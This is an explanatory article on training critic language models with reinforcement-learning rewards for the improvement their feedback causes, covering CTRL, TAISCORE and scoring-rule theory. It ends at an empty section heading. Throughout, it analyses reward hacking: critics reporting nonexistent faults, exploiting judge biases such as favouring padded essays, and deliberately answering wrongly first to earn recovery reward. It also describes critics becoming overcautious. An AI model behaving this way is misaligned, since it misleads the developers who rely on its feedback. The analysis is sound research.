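# What a critic model learns to do when it is rewarded for the improvement it causes

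## What is a critic model, and how is it rewarded for improvement?

A critic model is a language model that reads a piece of work and writes feedback on it. The work may be a program, a mathematical solution, an essay or the log of a web search, and most often another language model produced it. A second model, the reviser, uses the feedback to rewrite the work. Developers build such pairs because a model's first attempt often contains mistakes that specific feedback can fix. Because the feedback is plain text, a small critic can also guide a large commercial model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) outsiders can't access.

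One round of the loop starts with a draft, which is a model's first answer to a task. The critic reads the task and the draft and writes a critique. The reviser, often the same model that wrote the draft, reads all three and writes a revision. A grader, which may be a test suite, an answer key, a judge model or a person, then scores the revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The task was to write a Python function that checks whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. The draft checked whether every number had the same parity as its index, so it also required even numbers at even indexes. The critique pointed out the mismatch and recommended checking only the odd indexes.

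The first critics of this kind were mostly ordinary models prompted to give criticism. Since 2025, many developers have trained critics by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the quality of the revision or on its improvement over the draft. The obvious way for a critic to earn this reward is to diagnose faults accurately, but it may also earn it by reporting faults the draft does not have or by steering the reviser toward whatever is easiest to fix. Theory can settle which of these behaviours the reward favours, but not which ones trained critics actually show.

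### From a score to a training signal

Reinforcement learning can train the critic without anyone having to specify what a good critique looks like. The critic writes several critiques, the reviser acts on each, and the grader scores the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the critic's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the critiques that led to high scores and less likely to write the others.

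Most of the work discussed here uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares attempts at the same prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that GRPO reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and suppresses those that score below it. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of one draft, and two of them lead to a revision that passes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful critique gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each unsuccessful one gets about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the critic learns nothing from that draft.

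Two rewards need exact definitions. Write $x$ for the task, $y_0$ for the draft, $c$ for the critique, $y_1$ for the revision and $S(y)$ for the grader's score of an answer $y$. The **final-quality reward** pays the critic the revision's score:

$$R_{\text{final}} = S(y_1)$$

The **improvement reward** pays the difference between the revision's score and the draft's:

$$R_{\text{imp}} = S(y_1) - S(y_0)$$

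The score that the second formula subtracts is the baseline. Both rewards predate the recent wave of work. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) used the first formula, training a critic to maximise the task performance of a fixed GPT-3. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) used almost exactly the second. A small model wrote reflections on a larger model's attempt, and the small model's reward was the return of the next attempt minus the return of the previous one. When all the critiques being compared concern one draft, the baseline is a constant and the two rewards train the critic identically. Otherwise, they can train it differently.

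### CTRL

CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), a method from Xie and colleagues, is a convenient running example because every part of its loop is simple. The critic is a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model. The reviser is a frozen copy of the same model, meaning its weights don't change during training. The grader is a set of unit tests, which run a program on given inputs and compare its output with the right answer. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise, so this is a final-quality reward.

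Training used 18,820 competition problems. For each problem the model wrote four drafts, and for each draft the critic wrote groups of eight critiques. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt includes a rule against giving a solution. In use, the critic has no access to the tests and must judge the program by reading it.

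Reinforcement learning was the second of two stages. Few of the critiques a model might write lead to a successful revision, so a critic with no prior training in critiquing seldom produces one. Xie and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the critic learns by imitation. They ran the drafts through the tests, had a model write critiques using the results as a hint, and trained the critic to write the same critiques without the hint. For the second stage they tried PPO, an older algorithm that relies on an auxiliary network to predict how much reward a text will earn. The predictions were too unstable to use, and they attributed this to the fact that a critique's worth depends on accuracy, completeness and constructiveness all at once. GRPO doesn't need such predictions.

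The critic was tested on CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult competition problems. The last two columns show how many wrong drafts the revision fixed and how many correct drafts it broke, both as a percentage of all drafts.

| Feedback to the reviser | Pass rate (%) | Repaired (%) | Broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (draft only) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
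| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

The final pass rate of 11.76% is the initial 7.88% plus 4.73 points from wrong drafts that were fixed, minus 0.85 points from correct drafts that were broken. Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to what imitation had achieved, and almost two thirds of that came from breaking fewer correct programs. The imitation-only critic led the reviser to break nearly two in five of the drafts that were already correct; after reinforcement learning, it broke about one in nine. A single critique still fixed only about one wrong draft in twenty. But an untrained critic that could see the test results also reached 11.76%, so training helped the critic about as much as seeing the results would have.

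The gain was smaller on MBPP+, a set of easier exercises, where the pass rate rose from 77.83% to 78.84%. The critic also helped a reviser it had not trained with. When GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote and revised the programs, the CodeContests pass rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one critique.

Programs revised with the trained critic's feedback kept less of the draft than programs revised after the untrained model criticised its own work (an average similarity of 0.31 against 0.48). On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the unrevised drafts. Xie and colleagues suggest that the critic had become more likely to recommend major restructuring and that the resulting programs were more comprehensive. The lower similarity may partly come from the imitation stage, where the hints included advice to start over whenever a draft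 failed every test.

These results are from early 2025, and the low pass rates reflect the models of that time. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that solves 18.8% of CodeContests before any training for the task, and reaches 28.0% by training it jointly with a critic. That critic learns to predict test verdicts and gets no reward for revisions, so the comparison shows that CTRL's starting pass rate was low by later standards, but not which method is better.

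CTRL's successors report similar gains with much stronger revisers. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt tax calculations, let a small adviser comment, and rewarded the adviser if the final answer was right. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with the adviser before training and 76.8% after. The trained adviser also raised the score of GPT-5.2, which it had not trained with, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set held only 25 cases, so the exact sizes of these changes deserve little weight, but the untrained adviser's comments did harm, and training with this reward was enough to reverse it.

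The closest thing to a current benchmark is *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which trains an adviser to comment before each step of a task instead of after a draft. When rewarded only for the outcome, the adviser raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on a test of tool use from 57.8% to 61.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 54.9% to 58.9%. Adding selected corrections as a second training signal raised the scores to 67.8% and 63.1%, so the outcome reward alone had left a good deal unlearned.

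Other variants change what the critic is rewarded for. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards the usefulness of the refined answers. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains error detection first and helpfulness second. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reshapes the improvement reward so that gains near the top of the scale count for more. *ProCrit* (2026), on sarcasm detection, treats feedback that brings no observable improvement as neutral.

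### Why developers pay for the effect

A critic can instead be rewarded for the quality of the critique itself. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for CriticGPT, which critiques computer code. Contractors rated critiques, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and the critic was trained to earn high predicted ratings. Critiques are hard to rate because a contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice a serious bug that the critique fails to mention. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, so the rater has to weigh the real bugs against the false claims. To give the raters known bugs to look for, OpenAI paid them to insert bugs into the programs beforehand and record what they had inserted. This process is slow. Contractors who wrote their own critiques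 spent around fifty minutes on each.

A test suite avoids most of that expense. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a critique's helpfulness is hard to measure directly, so they use whether the revised program passes the tests as a proxy.

The second reason, which would remain even if raters were cheaper, is that a critique can be accurate, or look excellent, and change nothing. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a critic on about 10,000 worked examples until it judged 80.6% of solutions to competition mathematics problems correctly, against 51.8% for the untrained model. The reviser's accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques tended to locate errors without helping the reviser fix them. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts raised the reviser's accuracy to 18.5%, and adding a reward for successful revisions raised it to 21.2%. With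 a stronger base model, adding the revision reward raised accuracy only from 55.1% to 56.3%, and slightly lowered it on the previous year's problems.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found the same gap in writing tasks. They kept the draft and the reviser fixed and replaced a small critic with larger ones. A judge model rated the larger critics' feedback more highly, but the revisions were on average hardly better. Agrawal and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A flight-booking assistant searches reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier. Detailed advice on searching would be correct but wouldn't help, because the assistant already searches well.

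Direct grading can still work. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics for coding agents, which are programs that carry out long software tasks step by step. A strong judge model picked the best and worst of ten pieces of advice based on correctness and clarity, without considering whether the task eventually succeeded. Six agents gained between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Rewarding a critic for the improvement it causes is therefore one option, and it is most attractive where a trustworthy grader that is easy to run already exists.

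### What "incentive" means for a trained model

A human adviser on commission knows about the commission, but CTRL's method works whether or not its critic represents the tests, the score or the adjustment of its weights, all of which happen outside the text it reads. "Incentive" here refers to the reward and does not imply that the critic represents the reward or intends anything. For a given draft, let $r(c)$ be the average reward that a critique $c$ earns over the revisions it might lead to. The critic has an incentive toward a habit, such as reporting faults that do not exist, if critiques with that habit have a higher $r(c)$ than critiques of the same drafts without it.

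An incentive in this sense may not show up in the critic's behaviour. Training can reinforce only what the critic writes, so a habit that would raise the reward will not spread if it never appears in a group of eight critiques. CTRL, like most such methods, also lightly penalises the critic for drifting far from the starting model. A behaviour can also appear without an incentive. The critic trained only by imitation already led the reviser to break correct programs, and rewarding the critic for revisions then reduced the damage.

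CTRL's reward formula has no term for whether the critique is true. A false remark earns 1 if it happens to prompt a passing revision, and a correct diagnosis earns 0 if the reviser bungles the fix. Over many drafts, true critiques may well earn more reward, but that depends on the reviser and the grader and has to be established case by case.

Economists study the same structure among people as the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may have different interests, and the principal can base the agent's pay only on what the principal can observe. Here the developer who sets the reward is the principal, the critic is the agent, and the developer uses the revision's score as a proxy for the quality of the advice.

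## When does rewarding improvement amount to rewarding a good result?

When a critic receives a finished draft, rewarding it for improvement favors the same critique as rewarding it for a good result. The draft's score is already fixed when the critic begins to write, and subtracting the same number from every possible reward can't change which critique earns the most. Rewarding improvement looks riskier because a poor start leaves more room to improve, but this critic has no influence over the draft it starts from.

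To put this exactly, let $\pi(c \mid x, y_0)$ be the probability that the critic writes critique $c$ on reading task $x$ and draft $y_0$. The critic's average improvement reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{imp}}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[S(y_1)] - \mathbb{E}[S(y_0)]$$

Changing $\pi$ changes only the first term on the right, the average final-quality reward, so any $\pi$ that maximises one reward also maximises the other. This also holds for each draft separately. Every critique of a given draft receives $S(y_0)$ less under the improvement reward, so the difference in reward between any two critiques stays the same. An incentive, as defined earlier, is such a difference. For example, if reporting a nonexistent fault raises the average improvement reward by 0.1, it also raises the average final-quality reward by 0.1.

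### Four critiques of one draft

The training signal is identical too. In symbols, the GRPO weight that Xie and colleagues use, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the draft's score lowers $R_i$ and $\mu$ equally and leaves $\sigma$ alone. Suppose a draft passes 40% of its tests, the score is the share of tests passed, and the critic writes four critiques.

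| Critique | Final-quality reward | Improvement reward | Reward minus group mean (both) | Advantage (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the bug | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| Describes the bug vaguely | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| Approves the draft | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| Reports a nonexistent bug | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

The group means are 0.5 and 0.1, and both standard deviations are 0.29. Some versions of GRPO, including the one that *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on, don't divide by $\sigma$. The baseline still cancels in $R_i - \mu$.

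Approving the draft earned an improvement of zero, yet training makes that critique less likely because the others did better on average. *ProCrit* gives a critique +1 for a fix, −1 for damage and a supposedly neutral 0 otherwise. Its task has only two possible answers, sarcastic or not, so this is exactly the improvement reward. The zero is not neutral, because each critique is compared with others of the same draft, so a zero counts against it when others fix a wrong draft and in its favour when others spoil a correct one. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one would train the critic in the same way. A final-quality reward also needs no special penalty for harm. If three critiques leave a perfect draft alone and a fourth leads the reviser to ruin it, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 under either reward.

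In training algorithms that compare rewards across different drafts, subtracting the draft's score removes some of the luck of which draft the critic received. The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training, because the probabilities of all possible critiques sum to one, so a bonus shared by every critique of a draft can't make them all more likely. ReMax similarly subtracts the reward of the response a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. In research on teams of learning agents, a "difference utility" is the team's score minus some quantity outside the agent's control. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* relies on the theorem that every such reward is aligned with the team's score, and *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*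 attributes the appeal of such rewards to a better signal-to-noise ratio. For a critic, the subtraction reduces noise only if better drafts tend to lead to better revisions. If draft and revision scores vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the noise to fall.

*Critique-RL* comes closest to a direct test. In its preliminary runs on school mathematics problems, the critic became overcautious whether it was rewarded for improvement or for final quality. In both cases, the reviser changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones but fixed hardly any more of the wrong ones. In the full method, replacing the final-quality reward with the improvement reward lowered the reviser's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, from 48.6% to 48.2% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA. *Critique-RL* suggests that this is because the final-quality reward matches the test measure more directly.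 The algebra doesn't support that explanation, since the two rewards differ only by a number the critic can't affect. Chance seems more likely, because the gap on AQuA is only about seven of 254 answers.

### What the equivalence depends on

The cancellation applies to one draft and one critique, and it assumes the score is accurate. In practice, rewarding improvement amounts to rewarding good work only if the score tracks quality, the critic can't influence the baseline, the reward is linear in gains and losses, the critique causes the gain, and all rounds count equally.

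Write the grader's score as true quality plus an error, $S(y) = Q(y) + e(y)$. The improvement reward is then

$$R_{\text{imp}} = Q(y_1) - Q(y_0) + e(y_1) - e(y_0)$$

Subtracting the draft's score removes from the reported gain any grader bias that the draft and the revision share. It doesn't reduce the critic's incentive to exploit the grader's biases, because the critic can influence the grader's error on the revision, $e(y_1)$, but not its error on the draft, $e(y_0)$. If a judge model overrates long essays, advice to pad the essay raises the improvement reward as much as it raises the final-quality reward.

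The model under training can influence the baseline if it is a critic whose feedback shapes later drafts, or if it writes the drafts itself. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model that answers a science question, receives criticism and answers again, and it compares several such attempts as one group. A reward based on the final answer is the same for an attempt that was right from the start and one that recovered from an error. A plain improvement reward would reward only the recovery, which would give the model an incentive to answer wrongly at first.

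Linearity matters because a critic often can't tell whether a draft is correct. *Critique-RL* also tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong draft, 0.2 for keeping a correct draft correct, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong. On any single draft this ranks critiques as before. Now suppose that a draft is correct with probability $p$, and that recommending a change would break a correct draft with probability $b$ and fix a wrong one with probability $f$. Under the improvement reward the recommendation pays if

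$$(1-p)f > pb$$

whereas under the modified reward it pays if $(1-p)f > 0.2\,pb$. The critic can come out ahead even if its advice breaks four correct drafts for each wrong one it fixes. Critics trained this way did become aggressive: the reviser fixed more wrong answers, but the training failed to reduce the number of correct answers it broke. Other departures from linearity, such as a judge that reports only whether the revision is better, equal or worse, can favour easy fixes over important ones.

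For the fourth condition, let $\tilde{y}$ be the revision the reviser would have written with no critique at all. The improvement then has two parts:

$$R_{\text{imp}} = [S(y_1) - S(\tilde{y})] + [S(\tilde{y}) - S(y_0)]$$

The second bracket is what the reviser gains from simply trying again. Its average is another constant, so it inflates the critic's apparent value without changing which critique is best. The gain still distorts the credit in individual comparisons, because training reinforces an empty critique if a lucky second attempt follows it. One reward that Kim and colleagues tested has this problem, because the judge compares the revision with the draft without reading the critique. In their alternative, the judge also reads the critique and checks that it targets a real weakness and that the reviser acted on it.

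Finally, a critic may comment over several rounds. If every round counts equally, the intermediate scores cancel and the improvements add up to $S(y_T) - S(y_0)$, where $y_T$ is the last revision. If round $t$ has weight $w_t$, the total is

$$w_T S(y_T) - w_1 S(y_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (w_t - w_{t+1})\, S(y_t)$$

When later rounds weigh more, the terms in the sum are negative, so the critic earns more when intermediate drafts are poor. Suppose a draft has two faults that each lower its score by 0.3, and the second of two rounds counts double. Reporting both faults in the first round earns 0.6, while reporting one per round earns 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. When early rounds weigh more, the critic instead favors quick gains over repairs that need several rounds.

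### Paying an expert who recommends an action

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related contract. A principal asks an expert what to do, follows the advice, and pays according to the outcome. The theory grew out of the problem of paying forecasters. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens, and it is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximise the expected payment. The quadratic rule, for example, pays

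$$2p(\omega) - \sum_{\omega'} p(\omega')^2$$

when outcome $\omega$ occurs, where $p(\omega)$ is the probability the forecaster gave it. Some prediction markets pay for improvement, so that each forecaster receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one. As Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out, the forecaster can't change the previous score, so the subtraction leaves honesty optimal. They add that a forecaster with several turns may profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

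Othman and Sandholm, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), showed that ordinary scoring rules fail when the forecast determines what the principal does. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3, so wind is the better investment. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, even though the false claim about wind led the company to the worse investment.

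Oesterheld and Conitzer give a starker example in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best action leads to any of $m$ outcomes with equal probability, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores $1/m$ on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. A critic rewarded for predicting the revision's score would have the same incentive to give advice with a predictable result, even if that advice reliably fails.

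The principal can remedy this by choosing partly at random. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every action is strictly optimal only if every action has some chance of being chosen, so the principal must sometimes act against the advice. The conflict remains under a better decision rule, since in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) the rule that maximises the principal's welfare destroys the incentive for honesty. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies, such as scoring an outcome fixed before the decision or making experts compete, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) develops.

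Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the principal's behaviour simple and ask which payments still work. The expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the principal always follows the recommendation. They call a payment rule proper if honesty maximises the expert's expected payment whatever the expert believes. Apart from degenerate cases, a proper rule can give a strict incentive to report only the best action and its expected utility, and not, say, how uncertain the outcome is. The payment must also rise linearly with the utility the principal obtains, or not depend on it at all. When the principal has no private evidence, every proper rule has the form

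$$s(\hat\mu, y) = f(\hat\mu)\, y - g(\hat\mu)$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the expected utility the expert reports and $y$ is the utility that results. The expert in effect holds $f(\hat\mu)$ shares in the principal's project, each worth $y$, for which the expert pays $g(\hat\mu)$. The number of shares can't be negative and can't fall as $\hat\mu$ rises, and the price has to match.

A simple case for positive utilities is $f(\hat\mu) = \hat\mu$ and $g(\hat\mu) = \hat\mu^2/2$, which amounts to selling the expert shares at a price that starts at zero and rises with each purchase. An expert who expects a utility of 0.8 maximizes its expected profit by buying until the price reaches 0.8. It then holds 0.8 shares worth 0.64, for which it paid 0.32, so its profit is 0.32. An action with an expected utility of 0.5 would earn it only 0.125. The expert therefore recommends the better action and reveals that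 action's expected utility by when it stops buying.

In these terms, the critic gets one free share in the revision under the final-quality reward, and buys the same share for the draft's score under the improvement reward. Both rewards are proper, but neither gives the critic any incentive to forecast the result, because it holds one share whatever it predicts.

A proper rule gives an expert an incentive to recommend the best action. A critic's recommendation is whatever the reviser does after reading the critique. The rule doesn't test the critic's reasons, so an invented fault that prompts the best available revision still earns the full reward. Proper rules also exclude some bonuses that sound natural. No expert may profit when the project fails, and the principal can't in general pay experts by how far their reports change its beliefs. A bonus for the number of faults reported or the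 amount of text changed would likewise give the critic a reason to recommend something other than the best revision.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principal can still use an ordinary scoring rule to separately reward predictions of evidence that the advice doesn't affect. The draft's correctness is evidence of this kind, because the grader can score the draft whatever the reviser does next. The theory therefore supports adding a reward for correct verdicts, as *Critique-RL* does. Removing that reward from its second stage, along with a penalty that kept the critic close to its first-stage version, lowered the critic's detection accuracy on MATH from 82.8% to 77.7% and the reviser's accuracy from 48.6% to 47.3%. The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because the reviser reads the verdict. If a false verdict prompts a better revision, the critic loses the reward for a correct verdict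 but earns the reward for improvement.

### When looking for faults is costly

If the expert already knows everything, any positive share of the outcome is enough, but the size of the share matters when the expert has to investigate. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a principal who never learns what the experts could have found out or what it would have cost them. It sets the utility of the principal's best uninformed choice to zero, so a share in the outcome is a share in the gain over acting without advice. For a critic, the matching baseline would be the draft's score or the average score of an unaided revision, whichever is higher.

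Oesterheld and Conitzer measure a contract by its regret, which is how far the principal falls short of what it could achieve if it knew the costs and controlled the experts. Suppose one expert can discover something worth $H$ and receives a share $\alpha$ of the gain. If the investigation is free, the principal gives away $\alpha H$ unnecessarily. If it costs slightly more than $\alpha H$, the expert doesn't investigate, and the principal loses nearly $(1-\alpha)H$. A share of one half makes these two losses equal and limits the regret to $H/2$. With $n$ experts, each should receive $1/(n+1)$ of the gain, and the regret is then at most $n/(n+1)$ of what the ideal investigation would bring in before costs. They prove that no payment scheme can guarantee less regret without further assumptions, and that only this one achieves the bound.

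The one-half share and its main practical difficulty don't carry over to models. A developer gives up nothing by awarding reward, so a critic can be rewarded for the whole gain. Linear shares are awkward for people because bad advice leaves the expert owing money. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, rule that out and look for the smallest payments that still induce an agent to investigate. A model, however, can receive a negative reward. If the developer rounds negative improvements up to zero, the problem with human experts returns, because the critic is not penalized for harmful advice.

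What does carry over is the effect of a partial share on effort. Let $v(E)$ be the average gain from an investigation $E$ and $c(E)$ its cost. The principal would like the expert to maximise $v(E) - c(E)$, but an expert with share $\alpha$ maximises

$$v(E) - \frac{c(E)}{\alpha}$$

An expert who receives only part of the gain therefore chooses as if looking took more effort than it does. Suppose a quick read takes effort worth 1 and brings a gain of 6, while tracing the program line by line takes effort worth 4 and brings a gain of 10. The principal prefers the trace, which has a net value of 10 − 4 = 6, compared with 6 − 1 = 5 for the quick read. An expert with a half share prefers the quick read, which leaves 3 − 1 = 2, compared with 5 − 4 = 1 for the trace.

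When a critic's reward includes a penalty on length or computing time, the critic has to weigh the improvement it causes against that penalty. If the penalty equals the real cost to the developer, the critic makes the right trade-off. If the penalty is twice the real cost, the critic stops looking too soon, like an expert who bears the full cost of looking but receives only half the gain.

Rewarding a critic only for its verdicts can give it little reason to examine the drafts. Fewer than 8% of CTRL's drafts on CodeContests were correct, so such a critic could be right more than 92% of the time by calling every draft wrong. Careful checking could add less than 8 percentage points, and a modest penalty on length would outweigh that gain. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies the general problem of designing bounded rewards that make investigation worthwhile,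 even when it takes a lot of effort and only the agent knows how much. For a critic, a simpler remedy is to train on a balanced mix of correct and wrong drafts, where perfect checking would be 50 percentage points more accurate than giving every draft the same verdict.

GRPO can make a length penalty much stronger than the developer intended. Suppose four critiques of a hard draft all fail, and their rewards differ only by length penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Dividing these differences by their small standard deviation produces advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, about as large as those in the table above. The critic therefore learns to write less about drafts it has not examined closely enough. Without the division, the advantages would lie between −0.015 and +0.015, and the penalty would keep its intended size.

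## How much of the measured improvement did the critique cause?

The improvement reward credits the critic with the whole gain over the draft, including what a capable reviser would have gained by simply trying again. The critique's own effect is $S(y_1) - S(\tilde{y})$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the revision the reviser would have written without a critique. Measuring it takes an extra run in which the reviser sees only the task and the draft. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) defines "critique gain" as the difference in final score between otherwise identical runs with and without a critic.

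Kim and colleagues ran a fuller set of controls on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored by a judge model. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, wrote drafts that averaged 72.33 points out of 100. The same model then revised them, and only the feedback varied. The last column shows the gain minus the 0.97 points that the model gained by revising without feedback.

| Feedback to the reviser | Revision score | Gain over draft | Gain over no critique |
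|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 | – |
| Generic critique, the same for every text | 73.34 | +1.01 | +0.04 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of a different text | 72.88 | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| Off-the-shelf critic (gpt-oss-120B) | 73.82 | +1.49 | +0.52 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | +1.90 | +0.93 |
| Critic rewarded for outcome gain | 74.44 | +2.11 | +1.14 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of this text | 75.11 | +2.78 | +1.81 |

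Revising without a critique accounts for about a third of the best critic's apparent gain and nearly two thirds of the off-the-shelf critic's. The shuffled critiques, which the same critic wrote about other texts, led to worse results than no critique at all, presumably because the reviser tried to follow advice that didn't fit. This result rules out that detailed feedback helps regardless of its content. It also means that the 2.23-point gap between matched and shuffled critiques overstates what a critique adds to an unaided revision.

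### TAISCORE

The best critic in the table learned from a reward called TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), which is meant to credit a critique only for improvement that it brought about. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It first gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- **Critique quality:** whether the critique is true to the draft, specific, important and actionable.
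- **Uptake:** whether the revision follows the critique.
- **Targeted gain:** whether the revision is better on the issue the critique raised.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the critique and the revision keep to the original task.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used as the reward. The four diagnostic scores make the judge consider each question before it chooses the overall score, but no formula combines them. The judge is also instructed to give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, the reviser acts on each, and GRPO compares the four overall scores.

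TAISCORE uses the match between the advice and the edits as evidence of causation, because the judge has no unaided revision for comparison. A critic could therefore earn a high score by recommending a useful change that the reviser would have made anyway. The controls suggest that this was not the main source of the critic's success, since revisions made with matched critiques scored 1.81 points higher than unaided revisions.

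For the critic trained on outcome gain alone, the judge didn't read the critique. It returned 1 if the revision was better than the draft, 0.5 if they were roughly equal and 0 if it was worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this critic's smaller gain to the fact that its reward doesn't measure whether the critique caused the improvement. But the reward is also coarser than TAISCORE. With only three levels, several critiques of a draft often get the same score, and the critic then learns little from comparing them. A finer scale isn't enough by itself, because the critique-quality reward averaged six ten-point ratings and produced the weakest of the three trained critics. Still, the experiment doesn't show how much of TAISCORE's advantage comes from checking causation and how much from finer scoring.

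Kim and colleagues then used the critiques to train the reviser. A judge that couldn't see the critiques selected revisions that were better than their drafts, and the reviser learned to prefer each selected revision to its draft. On WritingBench, the reviser's score rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with the TAISCORE critic, 75.63 with the outcome-gain critic and 75.18 with the critique-quality critic. The TAISCORE critic's lead over the outcome-gain critic was 0.33 points, half what it was before the reviser was trained. Discarding failed revisions probably helped the weaker critics most. Alternating between training the critic and training the reviser for three rounds raised the reviser's score to 76.72.

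The TAISCORE critic's lead was larger on HelloBench's heuristic text generation tasks, which test creative reasoning and style in long texts. Scores there rose from 39.14 to 45.14 with the outcome-gain critic and to 53.78 with the TAISCORE critic. In research reports, the share of expected key points that the reviser covered rose from 71.9% to 74.4% with the outcome-gain critic and to 75.2% with the TAISCORE critic.

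Almost all of these scores come from judge models. Three people also compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the reviser trained with TAISCORE to the original model by 42 to 3, with 5 ties, and to a reviser trained with the off-the-shelf critic by 35 to 7. They did not compare it with the reviser trained with the outcome-gain critic, so the evidence that TAISCORE improves on a plain outcome reward comes only from judge models.

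A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the critique pairs they both ranked. Those critiques came from an ordinary Qwen3-8B, so the check doesn't show whether the judges would still agree about critiques from a critic trained with one of them as its judge. The experiments cover only creative writing and research reports, and the training used mostly Qwen models.

### Better-rated critiques, similar gains

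The same work helps explain why highly rated critiques may do little for the revision. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion one raised the rating of the critiques given to Qwen3-8B by 0.13 on a ten-point scale. But Qwen3-8B followed the critiques less closely (a drop of 0.22), and its gain rose by only 0.09. The average increase in gain across five such comparisons was also 0.09. Giving the same critique to a larger reviser raised the gain by an average of 0.39, over four times as much.

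One task called for a revised martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and the conflict. The smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the reviser did most of this. The larger critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser adopted only scattered pieces of it. The reviser scored 3.50 for following the larger critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's.

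A critique's effect depends on which model acts on it. Critics trained for one model also helped another, but less. When Kim and colleagues used feedback to train Qwen3-8B, the model gained 3.63 points with a critic trained for it, 2.75 with one trained for Qwen3-4B, and 2.29 with one trained for a small Llama model.

### What a no-critique control changes

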